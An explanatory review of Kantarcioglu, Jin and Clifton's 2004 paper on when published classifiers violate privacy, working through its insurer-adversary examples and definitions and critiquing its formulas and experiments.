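# "When do data mining results violate privacy?" (Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton, 2004)

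## What did the paper ask, and why did existing privacy methods not answer it?

*When do data mining results violate privacy?* (2004) is a paper by Murat Kantarcioglu, Jiashun Jin and Chris Clifton, then at Purdue University, who presented it in August 2004 at KDD, a yearly conference on data mining. Data mining is the search for patterns in large collections of data, and privacy-preserving data mining aims to find those patterns without exposing the records behind them. Most work on privacy-preserving data mining had concentrated on protecting the records. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton asked whether a pattern, once found and made available, can harm people's privacy even if nobody saw a record they should not have seen. Clifton had already put this question to specialists in March 2004, at a working group whose programme was published by DIMACS (2004), a research centre at Rutgers University.

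The paper deals with one kind of pattern, the classifier, which is a trained model that takes facts about a case and returns a category. *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Agrawal and Srikant, 2000) gives a small example from banking. The training data are six past borrowers, each with an age, a salary and a label of high or low credit risk. From these a program builds a decision tree, which is a sequence of tests. The tree rates applicants as high risk if they are under 25, or if they are older but earn less than 50,000, and as low risk otherwise. This matches the labels of all six borrowers, of whom three were under 25, one was older and earned less than 50,000, and two were in neither group. The bank can then use the tree to classify new applicants.

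### Two ways to hide the records

By 2004 researchers had two main ways of building a classifier from records they were not allowed to read. One, used by Agrawal and Srikant, was to add noise. Each person reports *x* + *r*, where *x* is the true value and *r* is a random number from a known distribution, so a salary of 50,000 might be reported as 71,000. In a 2002 conference tutorial, *Privacy, Security, and Data Mining*, Clifton calculated how much noise this takes. Suppose salaries range from 20,000 to 150,000, and a snooper who wants to be 95% sure of a salary should be unable to narrow it to less than half that range. Then *r* must come from an interval about 68,000 wide, from −34,000 to +34,000.

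A single report now reveals little about a person's true salary, but a program can still recover the distribution of salaries across the whole group. It starts from the guess that all salaries are equally common. For each noisy report, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true salary, given the noise and the current guess. It then averages these probabilities over all the reports to get a new guess, and repeats the process until the guess stops changing. In the experiments that Clifton summarised, the better versions of the method produced trees whose accuracy was within 5 to 15 percentage points of that of trees built from the true data.

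The recovered distribution can undo part of the protection that noise provides. In an example from Clifton's tutorial, every true value lies either between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and the noise lies between −1 and 1. A noisy report alone narrows the true value to a range of width 2. Someone who also knows the distribution can sometimes narrow it further. For example, a report of −0.5 must come from a true value between 0 and 0.5.

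Another approach, secure multiparty computation, is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together while revealing nothing but the result. They offer the same privacy as a trusted outsider who collects everyone's data, computes and announces the answer, and forgets the rest. The simplest case is adding private numbers. Say three hospitals have 5, 9 and 18 cases of an infection. The first picks a secret random number, such as 417, adds its own 5 and passes 422 to the second. The second adds 9 and passes 431 to the third. The third adds 18 and returns 449 to the first, which subtracts 417 and announces 32. Working versions do the arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that the running total reveals nothing, and they assume that the hospitals do not secretly share information with each other.

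In 2000 the cryptographers Yehuda Lindell and Benny Pinkas showed how two parties could build a whole decision tree in a similar way. In the research proposal *Distributed Data Mining to Protect Information Privacy*, Clifton, Du and Atallah write that the method guarantees that neither party learns anything about the other's data "except what might be revealed through the final decision tree".

That exception is part of the definition of security. A protocol is secure if each party could have simulated everything it saw using only its own input and the final output. The definition therefore allows a party to learn anything it can work out from the output, however private. Kantarcioglu's doctoral thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Data Mining and Processing on Horizontally Partitioned Data* (2005), gives an example in which two parties search their joint records for common patterns and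 learn that a certain pattern is frequent overall. If one party knows that the pattern is not frequent in its own records, it can infer that the pattern is frequent in the other's. It learns this private information even though the protocol worked correctly.

### A secure computation with an unsafe result

Researchers knew of the exception but mostly did not worry about it. In *Privacy-Preserving K-Means Clustering over Vertically Partitioned Data*, Vaidya and Clifton (2003) wrote that data mining results "rarely violate privacy", because they generally convey high-level knowledge rather than individual records. But in 2002 they and Kantarcioglu had published an example that shows why leaving out individual records is not enough to protect privacy.

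*Defining Privacy for Data Mining*, by Clifton, Kantarcioglu and Vaidya, gives an example in which two sites hold data about people. Most of the data is public, but whether a person has a certain sensitive disease is not. The sites use secure multiparty computation to build a decision tree that classifies people as high or low risk for the disease. The computation does not reveal any diagnosis, but both sites now have a tree that can estimate anyone's risk from public facts, so, in the paper's words, "the result itself violates privacy". Similarly, if the bank's tree predicted high or low risk of an illness, anybody who knew a colleague's age and rough salary could look up the colleague's risk.

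Adding noise to the records would not have helped, because Agrawal and Srikant's method is designed to produce a tree about as accurate as one built from the true records. A more accurate tree lets everyone make better estimates about everyone else.

A few researchers had tried to restrict data mining results. Some altered a database before its release to remove particular patterns designated as secret. *Using Sample Size to Limit Exposure to Data Mining* (Clifton, 2000) proposed releasing so few records that no mining tool could draw reliable conclusions from them. These methods address what data to release, but they offer little to someone who has a finished classifier and wants to know whether publishing it would do harm.

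Clifton and colleagues made two suggestions in 2002 that come closer. One was to limit how well anyone may classify a protected fact. They proposed that it should be impossible to learn from the data a classifier for AIDS whose positive answers are wrong less than 90% of the time. The 2004 paper kept the idea of using classification error to measure privacy but dropped the fixed limit, which ignores how well an adversary could have guessed without the classifier. If 3 people in 1,000 have the disease, a classifier whose positive answers are right 10% of the time obeys the rule, even though it raises the estimated chance of disease for each person it flags from 0.3% to 10%. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, declaring every patient ill is wrong only 50% of the time, so the rule is broken before anyone has mined any data.

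They also suggested a definition. Two people's records are *p*-indistinguishable if, for every efficient yes-or-no test, the probabilities of a "yes" for the two records differ by at most *p*. This compares people with each other, so it can miss a disclosure that affects everyone equally, as they pointed out. Their example is a protocol that counts how many people have a certain cancer. Afterwards every individual is equally likely to have it, but "there may be huge difference between prior and posterior probabilities". If the count is 400 in 1,000, everyone looks far more likely to be ill than before. The 2004 paper measures this change by comparing what an adversary can infer before and after the classifier is available.

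### Who knows what

Kantarcioglu and colleagues sort the facts about a person into three classes. Public data (*P*) are visible to everyone, including the adversary. In their medical example, these are a person's age, address and ancestors' causes of death. Sensitive data (*S*) must stay hidden from the adversary. An example is a prediction that someone will contract a terminal illness, which most people would want kept private. Unknown data (*U*), such as eating habits, are facts that the adversary lacks but that are not sensitive in themselves. Before anyone discloses an unknown fact, or publishes a model that predicts it, they must show that doing so will not help the adversary discover a sensitive one.

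The adversary is whoever tries to infer the sensitive data, such as an insurer. It sees all the public data but has limited computing power, so it can run only calculations whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This limit is a standard assumption in cryptography, where it rules out breaking a code by trying every key. It matters little in the 2004 paper, which compares the best possible prediction rules regardless of how long they take to compute.

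A more important assumption is that the adversary may already have some people's unknown or sensitive data. It can use those people as training examples to build its own classifier, so it may be able to guess sensitive facts quite well before anyone publishes anything. A published classifier therefore does harm only to the extent that it improves the adversary's guesses about people whose sensitive data it does not yet have. Earlier research on database security was mostly about whether someone could deduce a secret value exactly. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton note that it gave much less attention to probable guesses, which are what a classifier provides.

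With the three classes in hand, the authors could list the ways in which a classifier might be misused:

| The classifier takes | It predicts | How an adversary could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| public data | sensitive data | Run it on anyone, as with the disease tree of 2002 |
| public and unknown data | sensitive data | Enter the public facts and guess the unknown ones |
| public and sensitive data | public data | Try each possible sensitive value and see which one gives the public fact already on record |
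| public data | unknown data | Add the predicted facts to what is known about people and train a better classifier for the sensitive ones |

The misuse in the last row requires an adversary who already holds some people's sensitive data. Such an adversary might also learn more from a classifier that predicts sensitive data directly than its published accuracy suggests. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton analyse two of these cases, the guessing of unknown inputs and, at greater length, the classifier that predicts unknown data. They wanted to quantify the loss of privacy because most privacy laws balance it against a benefit and allow some uses of private data in the public interest. Their formal definition therefore counts a violation when the classifier reduces the adversary's error by at least a chosen amount.

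### Why a black box

Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton assumed throughout that the adversary has only black-box access to the classifier, which means it can submit a case and read the category that comes back but cannot look inside. They left fully open models out of the analysis. They warned that the description of such a model, for example the tests in a decision tree or the weights in a neural network, may itself reveal sensitive information, and that how much it reveals depends heavily on the kind of model. A single analysis of open models would not cover both naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, for example. A naive Bayes classifier consists of summary statistics such as proportions and averages, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by finding the most similar training records, so publishing the full model means publishing the training records.

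The black box is also the most favourable case for privacy. The authors point out that if a classifier does harm even when people can only query it, the only remedy is to restrict the queries. The same harm is possible with an open model, because anyone who has the whole model can also query it. However, showing that the black box is harmless doesn't establish that the open model is, since its internals may reveal more.

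A protocol that Kantarcioglu and Clifton published in 2003 shows how the black box could be built. It classifies airline passengers by risk while the government keeps its rules secret, the owner of the data keeps the passengers' details secret, and only a designated party learns the outcome. It relies on an extra site that handles encrypted data and must not collude with the others. Kantarcioglu estimated that 500 rules with 25 conditions each would require close to 5 megabits of traffic per passenger. A 2004 Purdue poster by Kantarcioglu and Clifton, *Privacy-preserving Mining of Horizontally Partitioned Data*, lists this protocol and the paper with Jin under the heading "Effect of Data Mining Results", apart from their work on the mining itself.

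Kantarcioglu's thesis of August 2005 has the same arrangement. Chapters 4 to 6 give protocols for finding association rules (patterns of the form "people with A and B tend to have C") and for nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes classification, all designed to reveal almost nothing except the final result. In an early chapter, Kantarcioglu assumes that this result is harmless in many cases. Chapter 7 is the 2004 paper and opens with the question of whether the models produced by such protocols "inherently violate privacy". Chapter 8 presents the passenger protocol. Kantarcioglu describes the problems in chapters 7 and 8 as "not considered at all prior to our work", which is slightly overstated given Clifton's 2000 paper and the earlier work on hiding patterns. But those earlier methods protected secrets by changing or withholding data, while the method in chapter 7 leaves the data alone and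 tests the model.

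## Can a model that predicts illness be published without helping an insurer?

An insurer could misuse a published model in two of the ways described earlier. If the model predicts early retirement from age and diagnosis, the insurer can use it in reverse. For a man who retired at 50, the insurer tries each diagnosis and notes which ones lead the model to predict retirement. If the model predicts disease, an insurer that already knows some customers' diagnoses can test it on those customers, learn for which kinds of people it is usually right, and rely on it more for similar applicants.

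Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton consider an adversary who has to guess some of a classifier's inputs. Their classifier is meant for public use and uses eating habits and lifestyle, among other inputs, to estimate whether someone will get a terminal illness at a young age. An insurer knows only the public inputs, but it can try one plausible diet after another. They show that, under certain assumptions, the insurer learns nothing from doing this, although they agree that it looks like a violation of privacy.

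### The insurer's best guess

The proof represents a person's public facts by one number, *P*, and the unknown facts by another, *U*. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is *r*. A person has the disease (*S* = 1) if *P* is at least as large as *U*, which by symmetry is true of half of all people. The classifier compares the two numbers. *P* and *U* are abstract in the paper, but one can think of *P* as inherited risk and *U* as the protection that healthy habits give, so that people fall ill when the risk outweighs the protection.

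Suppose first that the classifier is still secret. The insurer sees that an applicant's *P* has the value *p*, and wants to know how likely it is that *U* is no larger. Among people with this *p*, *U* has an average of *rp* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). The distance from that average up to *p* is (1 − *r*)*p*. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the probability of illness:

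Pr(*S* = 1 | *P* = *p*) = Φ( (1 − *r*)*p* / √(1 − *r*²) )

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If *r* = 0.5, then among applicants with *p* = 1, *U* averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.87. Their *p* is therefore 0.58 standard deviations above the average, and their probability of illness is about 72%. For applicants with *p* = −1, it is 28%. Because 1 − *r* is always positive, the probability is above one half whenever *p* is positive, whatever the value of *r*. The insurer's best rule is therefore to guess "ill" when *p* is positive and "healthy" otherwise.

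The paper gives the rule but doesn't calculate how often it is right. The guess is correct when *P* and *P* − *U* have the same sign. With *r* = 0.5, their correlation is also 0.5. Two normal variables with an average of 0 and a correlation of *c* have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*c*)/π, which here is 2/3.

Now suppose the classifier is public. For an applicant with *p* = 1, the insurer can pick a random value of *U* from those typical of such people and submit the pair. About 72% of these attempts return "ill" and the rest return "healthy", so an insurer that relies on a single answer will be right with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%. Without the classifier, it always guessed "ill" for such applicants and was right 72% of the time. If it submits many values and uses the majority answer, it will again guess "ill" and be right 72% of the time. The majority answer is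 "ill" for every positive *p*, so this method reproduces the rule the insurer used without the classifier.

The same calculation over the whole population, still with *r* = 0.5, gives these results:

| What the insurer does | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Guesses without knowing how *P* relates to the disease | 50% |
| Applies its own rule, "ill" if *p* is positive | 67% |
| Asks the classifier once, with a random typical *U* | 58% |
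| Asks many times and takes the majority answer | 67% |
| Asks once, with the applicant's true *U* | 100% |

The insurer generates its values of *U* from *p* and random numbers, so they contain no information about the applicant's real habits beyond what *p* already provides, and passing them through the classifier cannot add any. This reasoning holds for any distribution of *P* and *U*, not just bell curves, provided the insurer already knows how likely the disease is at each value of *P*.

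Applicants do gain from the model, because they know their own habits and can enter the true *U* to get the right answer every time. That is the reason for publishing it. But the last row of the table also applies to an insurer that asks about diet on its application form. That insurer goes from being right two-thirds of the time to always being right. In the thesis version of the example, Kantarcioglu says publication is harmless "as long as the adversary has no access" to the unknown values.

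According to the same passage, even publishing *r* would give the adversary no additional capability. That is true for yes-or-no guesses, but an insurer sets premiums by probabilities. For an applicant with *p* = 1, the probability of illness is 84% if *r* is 0, 72% if *r* is 0.5 and 59% if *r* is 0.9. An insurer with many past cases could estimate *r*, but one that knew only that a positive *p* is a bad sign would learn from *r* how much more to charge.

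### What the insurer must already know

Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton have so far assumed that the insurer already knows how the public facts relate to the disease. They defend this assumption by pointing out that causes of death are generally public, so an insurer could use people who have died as training examples. They add that the insurer's data would probably be as complete as the data used to build the published classifier. For some diseases, such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob, an accurate diagnosis required an examination after death, so the classifier's builders would also have needed data on people who had died.

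How well this assumption holds depends on the place. In England and Wales, anyone can order a death certificate that states the cause of death. American states are often stricter. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, anyone can get a certified copy in Florida, but without the confidential part that gives the cause of death, and in Delaware death certificates become public after 40 years. New York puts the cause of death in a confidential section of certificates issued since 1988 and limits disclosure of certificates to seven situations, according to Health Information & the Law's *Disclosure of Death Certificates*. One of the seven is state-approved medical or scientific research. A research team there might well get training data that an insurer could not, which is the reverse of the paper's assumption. A life insurer may still learn many causes of death from the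 claims it pays, but an employer or a landlord has no such source.

An insurer that does not know how *P* relates to the disease can only guess, and is right half the time. Once the classifier is public, the insurer can enter *U* = 0, the population average, for every applicant. The classifier then outputs "ill" whenever *p* is at least 0, which is the best possible rule for someone who sees only *P*. With one query per applicant, the insurer's accuracy rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton recognise that probing helps an adversary with no prior knowledge, but argue that a real insurer would have some.

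For an intermediate case, suppose an insurer has wrongly concluded from a few past cases that the risk becomes serious at *p* = 0.5 instead of 0. Its predictions are right about 64.5% of the time, and the classifier would add about two percentage points. So the same classifier, applied to the same people, can add nothing, two points or almost 17 points to an insurer's accuracy, depending on what the insurer knew beforehand. Inspecting the classifier alone therefore can't show how much it would help an insurer.

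A new classifier passes the test more easily when an adversary can already guess people's secrets well, because it adds less to what the adversary can guess. If one hospital has published a disease model, a second hospital can publish an equally accurate one and do no further harm by this measure.

Prior knowledge can also make a release more dangerous. In teaching slides, Clifton (2023) warned that an adversary may already know a lot and may need only one more piece of information to violate someone's privacy. For example, an insurer that has its customers' diets on file, but has never been able to relate them to the disease, can do so with the published classifier.

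Anyone publishing a classifier must therefore decide which adversaries to consider and estimate what each of them knows. Friedman, Wolff and Schuster object in *Providing k-Anonymity in Data Mining* that it is unclear how to apply the 2004 definition to a data mining algorithm so that its output is guaranteed to be private. They prefer a condition that a program can check while it builds the model. They extend *k*-anonymity, the rule that nobody should be able to link released information to a group of fewer than *k* people, from tables of data to models. The rule assumes that attackers know everyone's public attributes, but it requires no estimate of how well they could already guess the private ones.

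Their own example shows the drawback of this convenience. A mortgage company has 12 past clients, six good risks and six bad. Its decision tree sorts them into four groups of three, and the company publishes the number of good and bad risks in each group. The tree satisfies the rule for *k* = 2. But all three married women were bad risks, so anyone who knows that Donna is a married woman and a past client can conclude that she was a bad risk. Comparing guesses before and after publication would reveal the problem, because someone who knew only the overall proportions would go from a 50% chance of guessing correctly to certainty. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that *k*-anonymity has this weakness and that the 2004 approach addresses it.

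### The general formulas

The abstract of Clifton's March 2004 talk in the DIMACS programme describes metrics that are "consistent in the face of apparent problems". The paper's two general formulas, equations 7 and 8, do not fit that description. Kantarcioglu reprinted both unchanged in the thesis a year later.

Equation 7 is supposed to define a classifier's accuracy:

Σᵢ Pr(*C*(*x*) ≠ *i* | *z* = *i*) · Pr(*z* = *i*)

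In this formula, *C*(*x*) is the category the classifier returns and *z* is evidently the true one. The formula calculates the error rate by taking the share of each category's members that the classifier puts in another category, weighting it by the category's size, and adding up the results. A perfect classifier therefore scores 0. Suppose 10% of people are ill, and a classifier misses 40% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.085, although the classifier is right 91.5% of the time.

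On its own this would be a harmless slip in naming, but equation 8, the proposed measure for classifiers that predict sensitive data, also contains an error rate:

supᵢ ( Pr(*C*(*X*) ≠ *Y* | *Y* = *i*) − 1/*n*ᵢ )

*Y* is the true sensitive value, and "sup" means the largest result over all the categories. Neither the paper nor the thesis defines *n*ᵢ. If it is the number of categories, then 1/*n*ᵢ is the chance that a blind guess is right, and the formula subtracts this from the chance that the classifier is wrong. In the insurer example, the best rule is wrong for a third of the ill and a third of the healthy, so the formula gives 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. A more accurate classifier would score even lower, so the formula as printed cannot measure a loss of privacy. If *n*ᵢ is instead the number of people in category *i*, then 1/*n*ᵢ is close to zero in any large population, and the formula gives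 roughly the classifier's highest error rate in any category.

The authors may have meant to write "=" where the formula has "≠". The example then gives 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, which is exactly what the ignorant insurer gains. But the corrected formula still has problems:

- It gives a score of 1/2, the highest possible with two categories, to a classifier that declares everyone ill. Such a classifier is right about all the ill people and tells the insurer nothing about anyone.
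- It compares the classifier with a blind guess, so it reports a loss even when the insurer already had an equally good rule.
- The authors prescribe the same measure for classifiers that also take unknown data. With the true *U*, the classifier in the insurer example is always right, so the formula reports a loss of 1/2. The authors had just proved that an informed insurer who lacks *U* gains nothing.

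The damage is limited, because the formal definition that the authors use in the rest of the paper does not rely on equation 8.

Even a correct error rate is an average, and "When do data mining results violate privacy?" warns that an average may not protect the individual. If the adversary can tell which people the classifier is likely to get right, those people lose more privacy than the average suggests. In the insurer example, the insurer can tell from *p* which predictions are more reliable. With *r* = 0.5, the probability of illness is 88% for an applicant with *p* = 2 and only 52% for one with *p* = 0.1. An insurer that could previously be right no more than 50% of the time gains 38 percentage points on the first applicant and 2 on the second.

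## Can a classifier that predicts something harmless expose a secret?

A supermarket might publish a seemingly harmless model that predicts people's eating habits from their age, address and other public facts. An insurer may know which of a few dozen past customers developed a certain disease. It can run the model on those customers and look for a link between predicted diet and the disease. If it finds one, it can run the model on every new applicant to estimate their risk of the disease. The model then creates an inference channel, which is a way to work out protected information from permitted information. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton's formal definition is about channels of this kind.

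### The definition

The adversary knows the public data *P* and the sensitive data *S* of *t* people. Someone publishes a classifier *C* that predicts the unknown data *U* from *P*. The adversary can use its *t* examples to build a classifier for *S* from the public data alone, or it can add *C*'s answer, written *C*(*P*), as an extra input. Let ρ(*t*) be the lowest error it can reach without *C*, and ρ(*t*; *C*) the lowest it can reach with *C*. Definition 1 calls *C* (*t*, *p*)-privacy violating if

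ρ(*t*; *C*) ≤ ρ(*t*) − *p*

Here *p* is a margin between 0 and 1 that the user of the definition chooses. It is unrelated to the *p* that stood for an applicant's public value in the insurer example. If 100 examples let the adversary reach an error of 30% without *C* and 18% with it, then *C* is (100, 0.1)-privacy violating but not (100, 0.15)-privacy violating. A second version, (∞, *p*), instead compares the limits of the two errors as *t* goes to infinity.

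Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton call ρ(*t*) a Bayes error, which is the lowest error that any prediction rule can reach with the given information. Strictly speaking, a Bayes error is a property of the population, so it can't depend on *t*, the number of examples. In 2000 Clifton had separated the Bayes error from the effect of the sample by dividing a classifier's error into three parts: the Bayes error; the approximation error, which comes from using only one type of classifier, such as decision trees; and the estimation error, which comes from learning from a sample and is the part that someone can control through the sample size. So ρ(*t*) has to mean the best error reachable from *t* examples, averaged over the populations that the adversary considers possible. Without the averaging, the best rule would be a lucky guess that needs no examples.

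On this reading, nothing can meet the second version of the definition. *C* computes its answer from *P*, so any rule that uses *P* and *C*(*P*) is equivalent to one that uses *P* alone. An adversary with unlimited examples can learn the best such rule without *C*. The two limits are therefore equal, and no classifier can lower the error. An adversary restricted to one simple type of classifier might still gain, since *C* could supply a pattern that this type cannot express. But that gain would reduce the approximation error, which a Bayes error excludes.

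### What a few examples can do

With few examples, *C* can add a great deal. Suppose everyone has ten public yes/no attributes, and all 1,024 possible combinations are equally common. An arbitrary table assigns a "yes" or "no" to each combination, as if by coin toss, and a person's *U* is the entry for their combination. The sensitive fact *S* happens to equal *U*.

An insurer with 20 labelled people has seen at most 20 of the combinations. About 2% of new applicants match one of these, and the insurer knows their answers. For the rest, as Clifton wrote of such cases, "we will just be guessing". Those guesses are right about half the time, so the insurer is right about 51% of the time overall.

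Now someone publishes a classifier that reproduces the table. The insurer runs it on its 20 people, sees that the output matches the secret every time, and concludes that it always will. The insurer can go wrong only if all 20 people have the same secret value, because it then can't tell whether the secret matches the classifier's output or is the same for everyone. The chance of that is about two in a million, so the insurer's accuracy is nearly 100%.

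The advantage shrinks as the insurer collects more labelled people:

| Labelled people | Accuracy without *C* | Accuracy with *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51% | almost 100% |
| 200 | 59% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 81% | almost 100% |
| 4,000 | 99% | almost 100% |

Definition 1 is therefore right to make *t* part of the label.

An example from Clifton suggests why a real adversary might be in the position of the first row. An analyst wants to know which military bases support a secret aircraft, and can see how often each base orders food and fuel. With nine possible order patterns a month, there are 9¹², or about 282 billion, possible patterns a year. Clifton calculated that an analyst who treated every yearly pattern separately might still be wrong 40% of the time after more than 50 billion examples, each covering one base for one year. If the analyst sorted the bases into only six kinds, such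 as "far more fuel than food, low total", only one example could be released under the same bound. A published classifier can do this sorting for an adversary who would not have known which simple pattern to look for.

### Two overlapping groups

Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton use a Gaussian mixture in their own example, with a population of two overlapping groups. The sensitive fact is a person's group, which is the second with probability ε and the first with probability 1 − ε. *P* and *U* follow bell curves in both groups, with the same spread and correlation but different averages. The adversary knows how *P* is distributed in each group, but not how *U* is.

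Take two groups of equal size in which *P* and *U* are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. In the second group, the average of *P* is higher by 1 and the average of *U* by 2. An adversary who sees only *P* does best to assign each person to the group with the nearer average. This misclassifies anyone who is more than half a standard deviation from their own group's average in the direction of the other, which is 30.9% of people. If the adversary sees both *P* and *U*, the averages are √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 apart, and the error falls to 13.2%. Both error rates equal Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the averages, adjusted for spread and correlation. *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Cai and Zhang, 2018) gives this standard result, and *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) states it as a theorem.

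The paper's formula gives neither figure. It reads

(1 − ε) Φ̄((*a* + *z*)/√*z*) + ε Φ̄((*a* − *z*)/√*z*)

where *z* is the squared distance between the groups, *a* is log((1 − ε)/ε), and Φ̄(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above *x*. When the groups are equal in size, *a* is 0. The two shares are then Φ̄(√*z*) and Φ̄(−√*z*), which always add up to 1, so the formula puts the error at one half however far apart the groups are. With unequal groups it runs backwards. If 10% of people belong to the second group, it gives an error close to 0 when the groups almost coincide and close to 10% when they are far apart. Kantarcioglu repeated the formula in the thesis.

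The correct version is

(1 − ε) Φ̄((*a* + *z*/2)/√*z*) + ε Φ((*a* − *z*/2)/√*z*)

It agrees with the general formula for groups of any size in *Effect Size Estimation and Misclassification Rate Based Variable Selection* (2012). If the averages stay the same and 10% of people are in the second group, the error is 9.9% using *P* alone and 6.1% using *P* and *U*. An adversary who put everyone in the first group would be wrong 10% of the time, so *P* alone is almost useless here.

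The paper uses its formula to prove a lemma that learning *U* as well as *P* always lowers the error, unless the groups differ in *U* by exactly the amount their difference in *P* predicts. In the example above, that exception would require both groups to have the same average *U*. The lemma still holds after the correction, because the proof needs the error to fall steadily as *z* grows, and the corrected error does.

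The lemma concerns an adversary who learns people's actual *U*. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton also claim that revealing how *U* depends on *P* is just as harmful. They argue that an adversary who knows this dependence can draw a plausible *U* for each person and so construct a dataset with the same statistical properties as the real one.

This is true of the dataset but not of the people in it. As the insurer example showed, a simulated *U* adds no information about a real person beyond what *P* already provides. The adversary learns a rule with an error of 13.2%, but the rule needs two inputs and the adversary has only one, so its error for these people stays at 30.9%. If it applies the rule using one simulated *U* per person as if it were real, its error rises to about 39%.

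Publishing the dependence would still help an adversary that has people's real *U*, like the insurer with diets on file. Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton conclude from the supposed equivalence that, when *S* is highly correlated with *U*, revealing any good method of predicting *U* "may be problematic". The ten-attribute example supports that warning, but only because the adversary there had too few examples to find the pattern. In the Gaussian example, the adversary already knows everything about how *P* relates to *S*, so a prediction of *U* adds nothing.

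### Testing a classifier on data

Real data seldom follow a formula, so the authors propose a practical test, Algorithm 1:

1. Assume that the adversary has *t* people's public and sensitive data.
2. Train a classifier on these to predict *S* from *P*.
3. Train another on the same people, with *C*'s prediction for each person as an extra input.
4. If the second is significantly more accurate, conclude that publishing *C* creates an inference channel.

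Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton tried the idea on several datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, a standard source of test data. In each dataset, they treated the category to be predicted as sensitive and each of the other categorical attributes, in turn, as the unknown. They built decision trees with C4.5, a widely used program, using the default settings in the software package Weka. They measured accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into ten parts and predicts each part with a tree trained on the other nine.

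For each attribute, they ran six experiments. The first left the attribute out. The other five included it, keeping its true value with probability 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 and otherwise replacing it with a random wrong value.

Results for most datasets were similar to those for "credit-g", a set of credit records in which no attribute changed the accuracy by more than 2%. The other attributes already supplied most of what the tree could use. But in five datasets (credit-a, kr-vs-kp, primary-tumor, splice and vote), at least one attribute made a significant difference.

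*When do data mining results violate privacy?* discusses the credit-a dataset in detail. UCI's *Credit Approval* page describes it as 690 credit card applications with 15 attributes, whose names and values the suppliers replaced with meaningless symbols to protect confidentiality. The important attribute is A9, which KEEL's *Credit Approval data set* page lists as true/false. KEEL also counts 653 applications with no missing values. According to Northeastern University's *crx description*, 383 of the 690 applications belong to the larger category, so always guessing that category is right 55.5% of the time. The decision tree reached 72% accuracy without A9 and 86% with it. Adding a version of A9 that was right 60% of the time made no difference, but the gain was significant when A9 was right at least 80% of the time.

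The paper sets no threshold for "significant". An accuracy of 72% measured on 653 people has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a change of 2 points could easily be chance, while a change of 14 could not. Nobody outside the original source knows what A9 stands for, so we also can't tell whether people would consider it harmless.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments did not follow Algorithm 1, because they used a randomly corrupted copy of each person's true attribute instead of a classifier *C*. An adversary who receives this copy learns something about the person that may be absent from the public data, as if from an informant who is right 80% of the time. A classifier's prediction can't add such information, because the classifier works from the public data. The results therefore measure the effect of partly disclosing an attribute.

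The difference can make the measured harm too high. Suppose *U* is a coin toss unrelated to any public data, and *S* equals *U*. Every classifier for *U* is right half the time, so it is useless to the adversary. But a copy of *U* that is right 80% of the time raises the adversary's accuracy in guessing *S* from 50% to 80%.

It can also understate the harm. Suppose, in the example with ten public attributes and an insurer with 20 labelled people, that *S* now follows the table exactly, while *U* agrees with the table for only 80% of people. The best classifier for *U* reproduces the table, so it predicts *U* correctly 80% of the time, but the insurer can use it to predict *S* almost perfectly. A copy of *U* that is right 80% of the time matches *S* in only 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

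The credit-a experiment leaves out how well anyone could predict A9 from the other attributes. If the best possible classifier were right 65% of the time, the results for 80% accuracy and above would describe classifiers that cannot exist. Even if a classifier could reach 80%, its mistakes would fall on particular kinds of applicants, whereas the authors assigned mistakes at random.

A faithful test would need three separate sets of people. The tester would train *C* on the first set, using their public data and true *U*. For the second set, representing the adversary's *t* examples, the tester would compute *C*'s predictions from public data and train the two classifiers of Algorithm 1. Both classifiers would then predict *S* for the third set without using anyone's true *U*. The tester would repeat this with different random splits and different values of *t*. Varying *t* matters most because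 ten-fold cross-validation on 653 applications gives the adversary nearly 590 labelled people, while an insurer with only 20 or 50 such people might gain far more from a real classifier.

Kantarcioglu's thesis says that its techniques compute "a lower bound on the privacy loss". It doesn't give the reason, which is presumably that the test tries only one learning program. If C4.5 with default settings can reach 86%, an adversary with a better program can do at least as well. This argument is sound for the accuracy an adversary can reach with *C*'s help. It is weaker for the gain, which is what Definition 1 measures, because a better program might also do better without *C* and so narrow the gap. A figure that comes from corrupted copies of the truth isn't a lower bound for a real classifier, as the coin-toss example shows.

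### The comparison with real models

Song and Shmatikov (2019) later made a similar comparison in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They took neural networks trained for one task and adapted them to predict a sensitive attribute, using between 2% and 10% as much data as the original training set. They compared each adapted network with one trained from scratch on the same small set. This is close to Algorithm 1 with *t* varied, except that their adversary has the network itself and can reuse its inner layers, while Kantarcioglu, Jin and Clifton allow only black-box access.

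One network predicted the age of Twitter users from their tweets, and the sensitive attribute was which of 151 users had written a tweet. Adapting this network to identify the writer, instead of training a new one, raised accuracy by 13 percentage points with 2% of the data and by 7 points with 10%. The gain was larger with fewer labelled examples, as one would expect from the ten-attribute example. But for a network that recognised people in photographs, the gain rose from about 1 point to 6 as the data grew. For a network that predicted mortality risk from medical records, with the patient's age as the secret, there was almost no gain with any amount of data, and the adapted network did slightly worse in three of the five comparisons.

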